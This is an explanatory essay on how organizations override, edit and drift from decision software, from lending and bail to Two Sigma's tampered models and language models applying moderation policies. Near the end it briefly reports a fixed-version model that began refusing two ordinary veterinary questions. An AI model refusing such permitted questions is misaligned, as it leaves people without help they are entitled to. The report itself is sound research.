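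*Rise of the Machines* describes a randomized experiment in car lending in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2 percent higher profits and had 6.8 percent fewer defaults than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a phone call can add a fact about an obscure borrower who has few on record, whereas a complex loan usually comes with many recorded facts, which software is better at combining.

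*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also examines the loan officers' circumstances, at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Human experts made the company's lending decisions until 2020, and software alone made them from 2021. Because regulators had capped interest rates, the software could not offset high risk with a high rate, and it rejected so many applicants that the business no longer grew as the company wanted. In mid-2023 the company hired new loan officers, who saw the software's recommendation, interviewed the applicant for about half an hour, and then made the final decision.

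The software had recommended rejecting 61 percent of the applicants whose loans these officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, compared with an estimate of what the software's terms would have earned. But the changes increased profit in 52 percent of cases, so the average includes many good decisions as well as many bad ones.

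The officers did better when their notes contained information the software lacked, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or a promise of support from the borrower's family. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they might have a weekly target to meet. They also did worse when the industry was unfamiliar and in the half hour before dinner.

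In July 2024 the company began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated its officers. After that, the officers' extra information added more value and personal connections did less harm. Complexity and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because the officers had more to think about. These are correlations, and they cover only approved loans, so they leave out every applicant whom the software would have accepted but an officer rejected.

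Taken together, the studies support overrides by people who have learned something new about a case and have no personal stake in the decision. Lenders may find this hard to apply, because a loan officer who is short of a sales target can usually come up with new information to justify an override.

### Kentucky judges and the return of old habits

Studies of overrides rarely last long enough to show whether people's behavior changes, but research on Kentucky's courts is an exception. Judges there decide whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail, and whether release requires bail, which is money the court can keep if the person fails to appear. A 2011 law required a risk assessment as part of this decision. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which mistakenly places the law in Kansas, says that judges had to follow the score's recommendation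 or record a reason for departing from it.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), and the increase was larger for people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of this gain had disappeared, a decline that a six-month evaluation would have missed. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

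Total releases rose only slightly, presumably because many people released without bail would otherwise have paid it. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased.

The judges may have had political reasons to ignore the score. The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) summarizes a report in which Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac argue that Kentucky and Virginia select judges through a politicized process that rewards looking tough on crime. A judge may read in the newspaper about a robbery committed by someone they released, but will probably hear nothing more about a harmless person they jailed. The consequences of the two mistakes for the judge differ from their consequences for the public, so under the threshold formula the judge and the legislature would choose different thresholds even if they agreed about the risk.

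The judges may also have been learning. Missed court dates had gone up, and a conscientious judge might have responded by requiring bail more often. The gradual decline fits either explanation. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether judges became stricter mainly with the kinds of defendants who had missed court, or with everyone.

New Jersey moved away from cash bail in 2017 and introduced an algorithmic assessment, and the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell substantially. But Liu and colleagues caution that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from that of wider reforms made at the same time. They also point out that front-line staff might ignore a tool if they disagree with its goals. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment program for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely disregarded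 it.

### Meta's extra review for prominent accounts

Meta built a system for departing from its own score, whereas Kentucky's judges had departed from theirs one case at a time. In a statement reprinted by TipRanks, the Oversight Board said that Meta attempted to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99 percent accuracy would leave a million mistakes daily. Some of those would affect presidents, newspapers and film stars. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) explains that the company built cross-check to prevent wrongful enforcement by giving certain posts an additional review.

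The program grew to cover millions of accounts. The public learned of its size in 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on documents that whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program*. The Journal found that cross-check exempted high-profile users from some or all of the rules. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that the disclosures showed posts Meta would otherwise have removed had received billions of views.

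Some of Meta's staff had known about the problem for years. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential 2019 internal review that found widespread favoritism. The review stated, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly," and called the company's actions a breach of trust.

The original purpose was reasonable, and the threshold formula helps show where the program went wrong. Wrongly removing a post that a million people would see does far more damage than wrongly removing one that ten people would see, so W is higher for a famous account. But M is higher too, because a million people will see the violation if the post does break the rules. If both rise a thousandfold, W/(W + M) stays the same, and so should the threshold for removal. The larger audience justifies a better and quicker review. Leaving the post up for days while it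 waits for that review favors the famous account, because most people see a post soon after it appears.

The Board's December 2022 opinion, *Meta's cross-check program*, found that decisions on posts from listed users took more than five days on average, and that the program appeared to serve Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments. While reviewing the suspension of former President Trump, the Board had accused Meta of not being "fully forthcoming" about cross-check. Paul (2022), in *Meta Oversight Board calls for overhaul of controversial 'cross-check' system for VIPs*, reports that the Board made 32 nonbinding recommendations, including audits of the program's effects, more transparency, and a more systematic way of choosing who gets the extra review. Government officials could stay on the list, but only under criteria that Meta made public.

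Meta agreed to most of the recommendations at least in part, and said its changes would make the system more effective, accountable and equitable. According to its page about the case, Meta renamed the program's Early Response Secondary Review to Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024. It is unclear from the new name whether the list is shorter or the reviews are faster. The higher removal thresholds Meta announced in January 2025 should have reduced wrongful removals for ordinary users, which weakens the case for protecting selected accounts separately.

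### Designing software and hoping for behavior

In a 2008 article, Brian Pentland and Martha Feldman, who study organizational routines, adapted Kerr's phrase about rewarding A while hoping for B. Their subtitle refers to "the folly of designing artifacts, while hoping for patterns of action". By artifacts they mean things like written procedures, forms and software. A routine is what several people actually do, repeatedly, to get a job done. Software influences what they do, but so do their understanding of the job's purpose and their knowledge of how colleagues do it.

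The European bank set a cut-off and hoped it would lead to cautious lending. Instead, its officers made a routine of entering the facts, looking at the rating and then changing the facts. When managers tightened the cut-off but left the targets alone, they gave officers more reason to do this. Pentland and Feldman's argument suggests that a designer should start with the actions the organization wants and ask what would lead people to take them. For the bank, this would have meant looking at what officers do right after a rejection, and changing the bonus along with the cut-off.

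Sometimes the people in charge are comfortable with a difference between the system and the practice. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from daily work so that neither disturbs the other. This became known as decoupling. For example, a lender might buy a respected scoring model to satisfy its regulator while its branch managers go on lending to people they know.

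*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, finds that they cited risk scores selectively to lend legitimacy to punitive decisions while coping with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A score that a judge mentions only when it agrees with the decision has little influence on the outcome, but it makes the decision look more objective. *Judging Risk* reports that judges vary greatly in how they use risk assessments in sentencing, and that judges surveyed were divided about whether to use them at all.

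Cross-check fits the idea of decoupling only partly, because Meta enforced its rules against most users every day. But it told the public one thing and did another for a favored group, and an internal review had pointed this out two years before the newspapers did. The European bank is harder to classify. Its risk managers had all 442,255 attempts on file but rarely looked at them. They may not have realized what the file contained, or they may have preferred not to disrupt a good year's lending. How managers respond once someone shows them the practice is better evidence of their intent than the practice itself.

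### Staff who stop disagreeing

If an organization tries to prevent workarounds by making staff follow the software in every case, staff may accept its mistakes and eventually lose the ability to notice them. The doctors in the hospital study, for example, did little to correct the software's choice of patients.

Loan officers may defer too much as well. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University. Officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu's team encouraged them to evaluate the software's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This is compatible with the hiring study, because Hoffman and colleagues looked at managers who overruled a test whenever they liked, whereas Lu's team prompted officers to think about why they might disagree.

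There is less evidence that people lose skill, and the best of it comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Any loss of skill would have happened within months, among doctors who had already done thousands of these examinations.

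An organization can lose skill even if no individual does. When the Chinese lender wanted human judgment back in 2023, it put newly hired officers in charge of approvals instead of the experts from before 2021. An officer's lack of experience in the borrower's industry was one of the factors associated with worse results. Chen and colleagues do not compare the new officers with the old ones, so the effect of the break is unknown. But if organizations remember by doing, as Nelson and Winter proposed, the company would have lost some skill, because nobody there had decided on loans for about two and a half years.

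The evidence for harmful overrides is stronger than the evidence for lost skill, at least in lending and hiring, where several studies cover thousands of decisions. That supports limiting overrides in routine cases, but not removing people from the decision entirely. The slider experiment found real gains where records were thin, and a lender with no one left who can assess such borrowers will have trouble getting those gains back. An inexpensive compromise would be to have officers decide a small random share of applications before they see the score. This would keep them in practice, and they would have no reason to retype the facts because they would not know what the software recommended.

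## Changing a live system: approval, access and silent edits

The European bank's officers changed what went into the software, but people inside an organization can also change the software itself. They usually have to, because products, laws and prices change, and trading signals become less useful as rivals copy them. A system that nobody edits gradually stops doing what its owner wants. Edits can also cause drift, because whoever approved the system approved an earlier version.

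### Half the rules in a year

Digital Equipment Corporation, once one of the largest American computer makers, sold computers as collections of parts. Somebody had to check that the parts in each order would work together and decide where each one went. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) describes a program that did this for one of Digital's models. It made any changes the order needed and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together. Digital later called the program XCON. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 it was saving an estimated $25 million a year and had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, which means it got between 1,600 and 4,000 of them wrong.

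XCON consisted of if-then rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. Wright (1993) cites Digital's similar estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the program's product knowledge changed annually, and says this made maintenance expensive. Half of 6,200 rules is 3,100 a year, or about 12 every working day. If each change took one person half a day to write and test, Digital would have needed six people just to keep the program current.

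At that rate, a single approval of the program soon becomes outdated. If the changes fell on rules at random, only one rule in eight would be unchanged after three years. In practice more probably survived, because engineers would have edited the rules about new products repeatedly and left others alone.

The rules also affected one another, because they all acted on a shared description of the partly finished computer. What one rule added could trigger another rule or prevent it from applying. An engineer who wrote a rule to put a new disk drive in the first empty cabinet might find that a much older rule reserved that cabinet for something else. With 6,200 rules there are about 19 million pairs, too many for anyone to check.

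Digital's staff tried to make XCON easier to change. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a later account by the company's own experts, cites the 1986 paper "Taming of R1" and a 1988 paper on RIME, a new language for writing such rules. By 1987 Digital was rewriting XCON in RIME. Soloway and colleagues considered the old program's performance satisfactory even as it became harder to change, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason for an expensive rewrite.

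XCON's mistakes tended to come to light because a technician assembling a badly configured computer would find that a cable was missing. An investment model still produces a plausible list of trades after somebody alters it, so a mistaken change is harder to notice.

### Fourteen models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm whose models forecast the prices of stocks and other securities. It approved new models partly for their low correlation with its existing ones, since a forecast that duplicates existing forecasts adds nothing. But the parameters that controlled this correlation, numbers a model reads when it runs, were stored in a database outside the approval process. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order against the firm for failing to fix this gap.

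A simplified example shows how much one parameter can do. Let E be the combined forecast of a firm's existing models, and let N be new information that is unrelated to E and varies by the same amount. A modeler's raw forecast is

R = 0.8E + 0.6N

which has a correlation of 0.8 with E. To make it distinctive, the modeler subtracts what the firm already has:

F = R − kE

With the parameter k at 0.8, F is 0.6N. Its correlation with E is zero, and the firm approves it. If somebody later sets k to 0 in the database, F becomes R again, even though the approved code hasn't changed. The firm adds F to E before it trades, so this edit changes its total forecast from E + 0.6N to 1.8E + 0.6N. It now bets 80 percent more on opinions it already held, while still believing that F diversifies its bets.

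The altered model also looks more accurate. Suppose E has a correlation of 0.05 with later returns and N has a correlation of 0.01. The approved model has a correlation of 0.01 with returns, and the altered one has 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.046. A firm that paid modelers for the accuracy of their own models would pay much more for the version that added nothing new. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, a law firm's commentary on the order, points out that pay arrangements can reward tampering.

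The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarizes its complaint alleging that Jian Wu, a modeler at Two Sigma, secretly changed at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively replicated other models' forecasts. According to AML Intelligence, a trade publication, authorities say the firm used Wu's models more often because it believed they were sufficiently different from the others.

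Some funds gained over $400 million from the changes, while others lost about $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. The winners included funds in which the firm's own employees invest, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). Together, the funds came out at least $235 million ahead, so anyone watching only the firm's total profit would have seen nothing wrong. But the gains departed from the firm's intended judgment as much as the losses did. In the SEC's account, Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that its strategies did not call for.

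### Four years of warnings

Two Sigma's staff had noticed the weakness long before anyone exploited it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By March 2019 | Employees have recognized that modelers can freely change parameters in the database |
| November 2021 | Wu's alleged changes begin |
| 2022 | The firm introduces tickets for parameter changes |
| 2023 | Employees notice unexpectedly high correlations between Wu's models and others, and the firm investigates |
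| August 2023 | The alleged changes end, and the firm deals with the weakness |
| 2024 | The firm fires Wu |
| January 2025 | The firm settles with the SEC |
| September 2025 | Prosecutors announce Wu's indictment |

Carlton Fields says employees warned senior management that some of their colleagues had "unfettered access" to the parameters. The 2022 ticket procedure left that access in place. It logged changes but did not require anyone to review them. Such a log can help investigators afterward, but it prevents very little. A modeler could describe a change as routine tuning, and nobody was responsible for comparing the new value with the one the firm had approved.

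The firm caught the problem by checking correlation, the property on which it had approved the models. Authorities say Wu then made more unauthorized changes to hide the earlier ones. A firm that suspects tampering should presumably remove the suspect's access before investigating.

Closing the database would not have solved everything. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform once the firm released them. If so, the approvals relied on misleading evidence.

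Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and its two advisory companies paid a total of $90 million in penalties. Wu faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors allege that Two Sigma paid him about $23 million as a result of the scheme, and that he spent part of it on a Manhattan apartment. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment, and there appears to have been no public report of an arrest or trial since.

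### A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg

The fault at AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm that managed between $70 billion and $100 billion, was accidental. Its co-founder Barr Rosenberg, a pioneer of investing by computer model, had written the original program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) describes the program's three components. One estimated which companies were good value, another estimated risk, and an "optimizer" balanced the two and recommended a portfolio.

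In April 2007 the firm began using a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, but the programmers left out the step to convert the decimals to percentages. The optimizer therefore read a risk of 0.15, meaning 15 percent, as 0.15 percent.

The mistake affected common factor risks, which many companies share, such as exposure to one industry. Suppose a portfolio holds equal amounts of 100 oil companies. Each has a risk of its own of 20 percent (the standard deviation of its yearly return), and all of them share an oil-price risk of 15 percent. The companies' own risks largely cancel out, leaving 20/√100, or 2 percent, but the shared risk does not. The portfolio's true risk is

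√(15² + 2²) = 15.1 percent

With the shared risk a hundred times too small, the optimizer calculates

√(0.15² + 2²) = 2.0 percent

and treats a huge bet on oil as a safe, diversified portfolio. AXA Rosenberg's clients did in fact complain that they had too much money in certain industries.

An employee found the error in June 2009 while working on the next version of the risk model, and wanted to fix it immediately. According to the SEC, Rosenberg told the few colleagues who knew to keep quiet and wait for the new version. In September the firm's investment committee authorized changes that corrected the error in American-managed portfolios, but the repair was still a silent edit, because some committee members did not know the changes were meant to correct an error.

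In October Rosenberg told the board he was "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model. An employee told the chief executive about the error in November, and by then the firm had corrected the other portfolios. According to the SEC's announcement of the case (SEC, 2011), the firm disclosed the error to SEC staff in late March 2010, after learning that they were about to examine it. The firm told clients on April 15.

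The error cost clients about $217 million. In February 2011 the firm agreed to repay them and to pay a $25 million penalty. That September Rosenberg accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the industry, without admitting or denying the findings. He and the firm then agreed to pay $65 million to settle a lawsuit by investors, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported.

Pittman (2017), in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, is more sympathetic to Rosenberg's decision than the SEC was. Pittman, a lawyer who had represented the firm but not Rosenberg, argues that errors are a normal part of building models and that deciding when to correct one is an investment decision. In his reading, the employee and Rosenberg disagreed only about timing and whom to tell. He also notes that the losses came to about 0.22 percent of assets, that the error harmed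 608 of 1,421 portfolios, and that the SEC's orders contain no evidence that clients would have benefited if Rosenberg had told others.

Correcting the optimizer would have changed its recommendations for hundreds of portfolios, and a hurried repair can introduce a new error, so a firm could reasonably wait a few weeks to test the fix. But Rosenberg could have waited without hiding anything, and the SEC found that he had not asked for any analysis of what the error was costing. Without that analysis, he had little basis for deciding that the fix could wait.

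The SEC's case against Rosenberg was about the concealment, but clients probably lost most of the money to the accidental error before he decided to conceal it in June 2009. If the loss had accumulated evenly from April 2007, only about $22 million to $31 million would have come after that decision, depending on when each portfolio got the correction. The true figure could be quite different because markets were so turbulent in 2008.

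Too many people at Two Sigma could change the parameters. AXA Rosenberg gave full access to its code only to Rosenberg and a small group of trusted employees. Restricting access this way makes it difficult for outsiders to tamper with the code, but it also leaves few people able to find a mistake or contradict the founder about it.

### Why a known weakness can last for years

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, though the design did not allow for any. Each time, they analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. As the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them.

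Open access to Two Sigma's database could have become acceptable in the same way. The database stayed open from March 2019 to November 2021 without any known tampering, and managers may have taken this as a sign that the danger was small. But 32 months without known tampering was weak evidence of that, because even with a 20 percent chance of tampering each year, the firm would have had a 55 percent chance of getting through the period without any.

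A more ordinary explanation would be that researchers and engineers disagreed about the remedy and no manager was responsible for both. Researchers want to adjust their models quickly, and a lock on the database would make them wait for approval. Engineers would have to build the lock, and somebody would have to review every change. A disagreement like this could let the weakness last for years even though everyone thought it was serious. Tickets might be the compromise, because they create a record without slowing anyone down. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) mentions that Two Sigma's co-founders were also falling out, which can't have made decisions easier but may have had nothing to do with the database.

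The ordinary explanation seems sufficient, and it fits the warnings better. Vaughan's engineers had convinced themselves that the seals were safe enough, whereas Two Sigma's employees kept telling senior managers about the problem. Managers may still have come to see those warnings as routine. Their messages from 2020 and 2021 would help show which explanation is right. Vaughan's theory applies if they cited the lack of incidents as a reason to leave the database open, but not if they mostly argued about who should build the access controls.

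Normalization doesn't describe Rosenberg's conduct well, because he made his decision within days of hearing about the error, but it may describe something about his industry. Pittman is right that models always contain errors, but people who hear this often enough may treat even a hundredfold mistake in a risk calculation as routine.

### What an approval has to cover

An approval is only useful if it covers everything that affects the system's decisions. Two Sigma's approvals left out the parameters. AXA Rosenberg validated its model before using it, but evidently did not run a test that would have exposed the faulty link to the optimizer.

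These omissions need different remedies. A firm can store the approved parameters with the code, compute a hash of both (a short string like the ones platforms use to match images), and block the trading program from running if the hash has changed. In the earlier example, this would stop a modeler from changing k, unless the same modeler could also approve the new hash. It would not catch the missing conversion, because the version AXA Rosenberg approved already had that error. To find it, the firm could have run the optimizer on an invented portfolio of 100 oil companies and checked that the calculated risk was about 15 percent, not 2.

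The SEC blamed AXA Rosenberg's compliance program for not addressing the risks of developing, testing and changing the model. Pittman replies that no testing catches every error, and that it is unrealistic to expect compliance officers to supervise programming. He is probably right that a lawyer reading the code would not have spotted the missing conversion, but someone independent of the programmers has to understand the code. In 2019 the SEC fined the online lender Prosper $3 million over a coding error that gave investors inaccurate performance data. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) notes that Prosper's staff conceded several times that they did not understand how the code worked.

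Approvers also need to know what an edit is for, which some members of AXA Rosenberg's investment committee did not. An expiry date would help with emergency changes. The engineer in the earlier example who lowered a platform's removal threshold to 0.8 during a bad week could have set it to return to 0.9 after seven days unless somebody renewed the change.

People who have to approve twelve routine edits a day, as at Digital, may stop reading them. An organization could decide how closely to review an edit by running last month's cases through the system with and without it, then counting the decisions that change, giving more weight to those with higher stakes. A lender might approve an edit after a quick look if it changes fewer than one decision in a thousand. But fifty such edits, none carefully reviewed, could together change almost 5 percent of decisions, so the lender should also compare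 each new version with the last one its senior staff examined in full.

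## Written policies applied by language models

Digital's engineers changed what XCON did by rewriting its rules. An organization that uses a language model can change what its system does by editing a sentence of ordinary English. The company that supplies the model can also change what the system does by changing the model, even if the organization's wording stays the same.

In earlier systems, people narrowed a policy before the software ran, either by writing exact conditions or by labelling posts to train a classifier. A language model can apply the written policy directly to a case, including words like "harassment" that no programmer has defined. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla et al., 2025) describes one way to do this, which is to put the policy in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each case. Another way is to use the policy in training, so that it influences the model's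 later behavior even when the text is absent.

The prompt is attractive because it is quick to change. A platform that decides to let people quote a slur to object to it can add a sentence the same afternoon, whereas a classifier would need new labels and retraining. But the model's developer has its own instructions, and Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that these take priority over the platform's. The model also has to interpret the policy again for every post, unlike Bridgewater's Pat, which turns a plan into code that ordinary software can check.

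### One rule and two readings

Suppose a platform's whole policy on insults is "Remove posts that insult another member. Friendly teasing is allowed." One member writes to another, "Happy birthday, you useless old goat." One model leaves the post up because people mostly send birthday greetings to friends. Another removes it because it contains an insult and nothing in it shows that the members know each other. Both decisions fit the policy, which doesn't specify what to do when the relationship is unclear.

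The two models could also be last month's and this month's versions of the same model. Suppose 10,000 posts a month contain something like an insult, and 3,000 of them are doubtful in this way. The policy staff, who can look up whether two members are friends, would remove 1,000 of the 3,000. The old version leaves all 3,000 up, the new version removes them all, and both agree with the staff on the other posts. Divergence rises from 10 percent, for the 1,000 posts wrongly left up, to 20 percent, for the 2,000 wrongly removed, although the posts, the policy and the staff's opinions haven't changed. The platform could add a sentence about doubtful cases to the policy, but somebody would first have to notice that one was needed.

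### How far models agree on the same policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could apply a real moderation policy to 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. A quarter of the posts were random, Bluesky had labelled a quarter as harmful, a quarter were unlabelled but closely resembled the labelled ones, and the rest came from organizations such as news outlets. Two researchers judged every post, and a third settled disagreements. The models received the same posts with up to 177 rules. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the missing details from the company that supplies its automatic filters.

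Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label. They agreed least on posts Bluesky had labelled, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen found it acceptable, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions, much as with the birthday greeting. Two researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.27 on a similar scale, which suggests that the policy leaves many of these cases open and that a better model would not settle them.

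The researchers also varied how much of the policy they gave the models. On the random posts, 95 percent of Gemma's decisions about whether to flag a post, and 96 percent of Qwen's, stayed the same throughout. Even so, each model changed its decision on more posts than the human annotators thought broke the rules, which was only 2.7 percent. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought it closer to the human rate.

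Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model on the random posts, found 67 percent of the violations, compared with 12 percent for Bluesky's own system. But only 55 percent of the posts Gemini flagged broke a rule, while all of the posts Bluesky's system flagged did. In 1,000 random posts with 27 violations, Gemini would catch about 15 more violations than Bluesky's system and wrongly flag about 15 harmless posts, so it is the better choice only for a platform that considers a wrongful flag less harmful than a miss. Bluesky may well be such a platform, because a flag there often adds a warning label instead of removing the post.

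Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the detailed rules with ten past decisions for each label. Gemini did about equally well either way, but Gemma took more than six times as long per post with the past decisions as with the rules.

Adding definitions to a policy doesn't help when a post lacks the facts needed to apply them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave eight systems 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of a community sometimes use a slur among themselves with pride or affection, so at least five people from the targeted community had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o and Llama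 3, which were among those tested. Current accuracy may therefore be better, but a newer model still can't tell from a short post who wrote it.

Models can agree with one another and still misunderstand the policy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the scoring instructions made model judges agree more with one another but not more with people. If five models all read "friendly teasing" too narrowly, a sixth that does the same will only make the platform more confident in the mistake.

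### Rewording the policy

A company's lawyers may tidy up a policy without meaning to change any decision. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured how such edits affect language models' judgments in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* The models read records of what AI agents had done and judged whether each was safe under a written policy. The researchers reworded the policy by rearranging sentences, replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that the meaning was unchanged. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the researchers also ran the original policy three times and subtracted the changes that occurred without rewording.

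| Model | Verdicts that differed when rerun | Extra changes, all equivalent rewordings | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes when a strict policy became lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

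In Weng and colleagues' tests, the four smaller models responded more strongly to changes in the policy's meaning than to changes in its layout. Making the policy lenient changed at least 32 percent of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, while moving the exceptions changed at most 9.1 percent. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the models respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". The models did respond somewhat to layout, even in clear cases, where equivalent rewordings changed between 2.7 and 6.5 percent of verdicts beyond the usual variation.

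Rewording the policy changed no more verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large model in the study, than rerunning the same prompt did. The model gave different answers to an identical prompt 6.3 percent of the time, so a platform that used it would have more reason to worry about treating identical posts differently than about its lawyers' edits. The choice of model mattered more than rewording or rerunning, as pairs of models agreed on 63 to 88 percent of cases.

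The wording of a case can also affect the decision. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested many rewritten versions of the same customer complaints. When GPT-4o-mini decided whether to award money, two versions of one complaint got different answers 5 percent of the time. Excluding versions that might have changed the facts left the figure at 4.7 percent. A human clerk might well do the same, but a company that automates complaints to treat customers consistently should know about it.

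### New versions of the same model

The largest effect of an update comes from scientific reviewing, where the "policy" is a conference's review form. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review the same 24 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 82 percent of them on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, from September, did so for 12 percent. Rerunning either version moved only one paper between the accept and reject sides, so chance doesn't explain the difference. In a preregistered test on 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between the same two versions.

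Telling the models what share of papers to accept did not help. When Guo added that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted and asked the models to rate accordingly, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate stayed at 12 percent and Opus 4.6's rose to 92 percent. But the two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers. A conference could therefore ask for rankings and choose its own cut-off, which would remove most of the drift.

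The newer version, Opus 5.5, wasn't necessarily worse and may have noticed more real faults. After Guo rewrote both versions' critiques in neutral language, the newer version's typically listed 27 weaknesses per paper and the older version's 12. Another model checked a sample and found that the papers' text supported 83 percent of the newer version's points and 87 percent of the older version's. Human reviewers placed 31 percent of their reviews of the 24 papers on the accept side. By that standard, the older version was far too generous and the newer one somewhat too strict, so the update brought the overall share of accepts closer to the human rate. An organization that had built its process around the older version would still have faced an abrupt change.

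Other updates have been less drastic, and not all of them made models stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open models that scored research proposals. Qwen became more lenient, Mistral's average also moved that way, and Gemma may have become stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five updates it examined in essay scoring changed how severely the model marked, in directions that varied even within one company's models. The main counterexample is *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which found no reliable change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax models. But severity can change while accuracy stays the same. A lender's model could wrongly approve 50 applicants out of 1,000 before an update and wrongly reject 50 after it, and its accuracy would be 95 percent both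 times. A new version can also be more accurate overall and still fail on cases the old one got right, as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) points out.

An organization can ask its supplier for a fixed version of a model, but this only partly prevents the model's answers from changing. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), rerunning fixed versions changed about 5 percent of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The supplier may also change the software around the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model with a fixed version number that began to refuse two veterinary questions between June and August.

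Chatbot users have even less protection from changes to the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports the results of questioning Claude Sonnet 5 through its chat interface every day in September 2026. On six days, the model gave a different date for the end of its training data. On those days it also wrote longer comments and gave proposed reforms an average score of 3.41 instead of 3.67, while its scores for presidents' actions hardly changed. Anthropic was probably running a different model or configuration under the same name.

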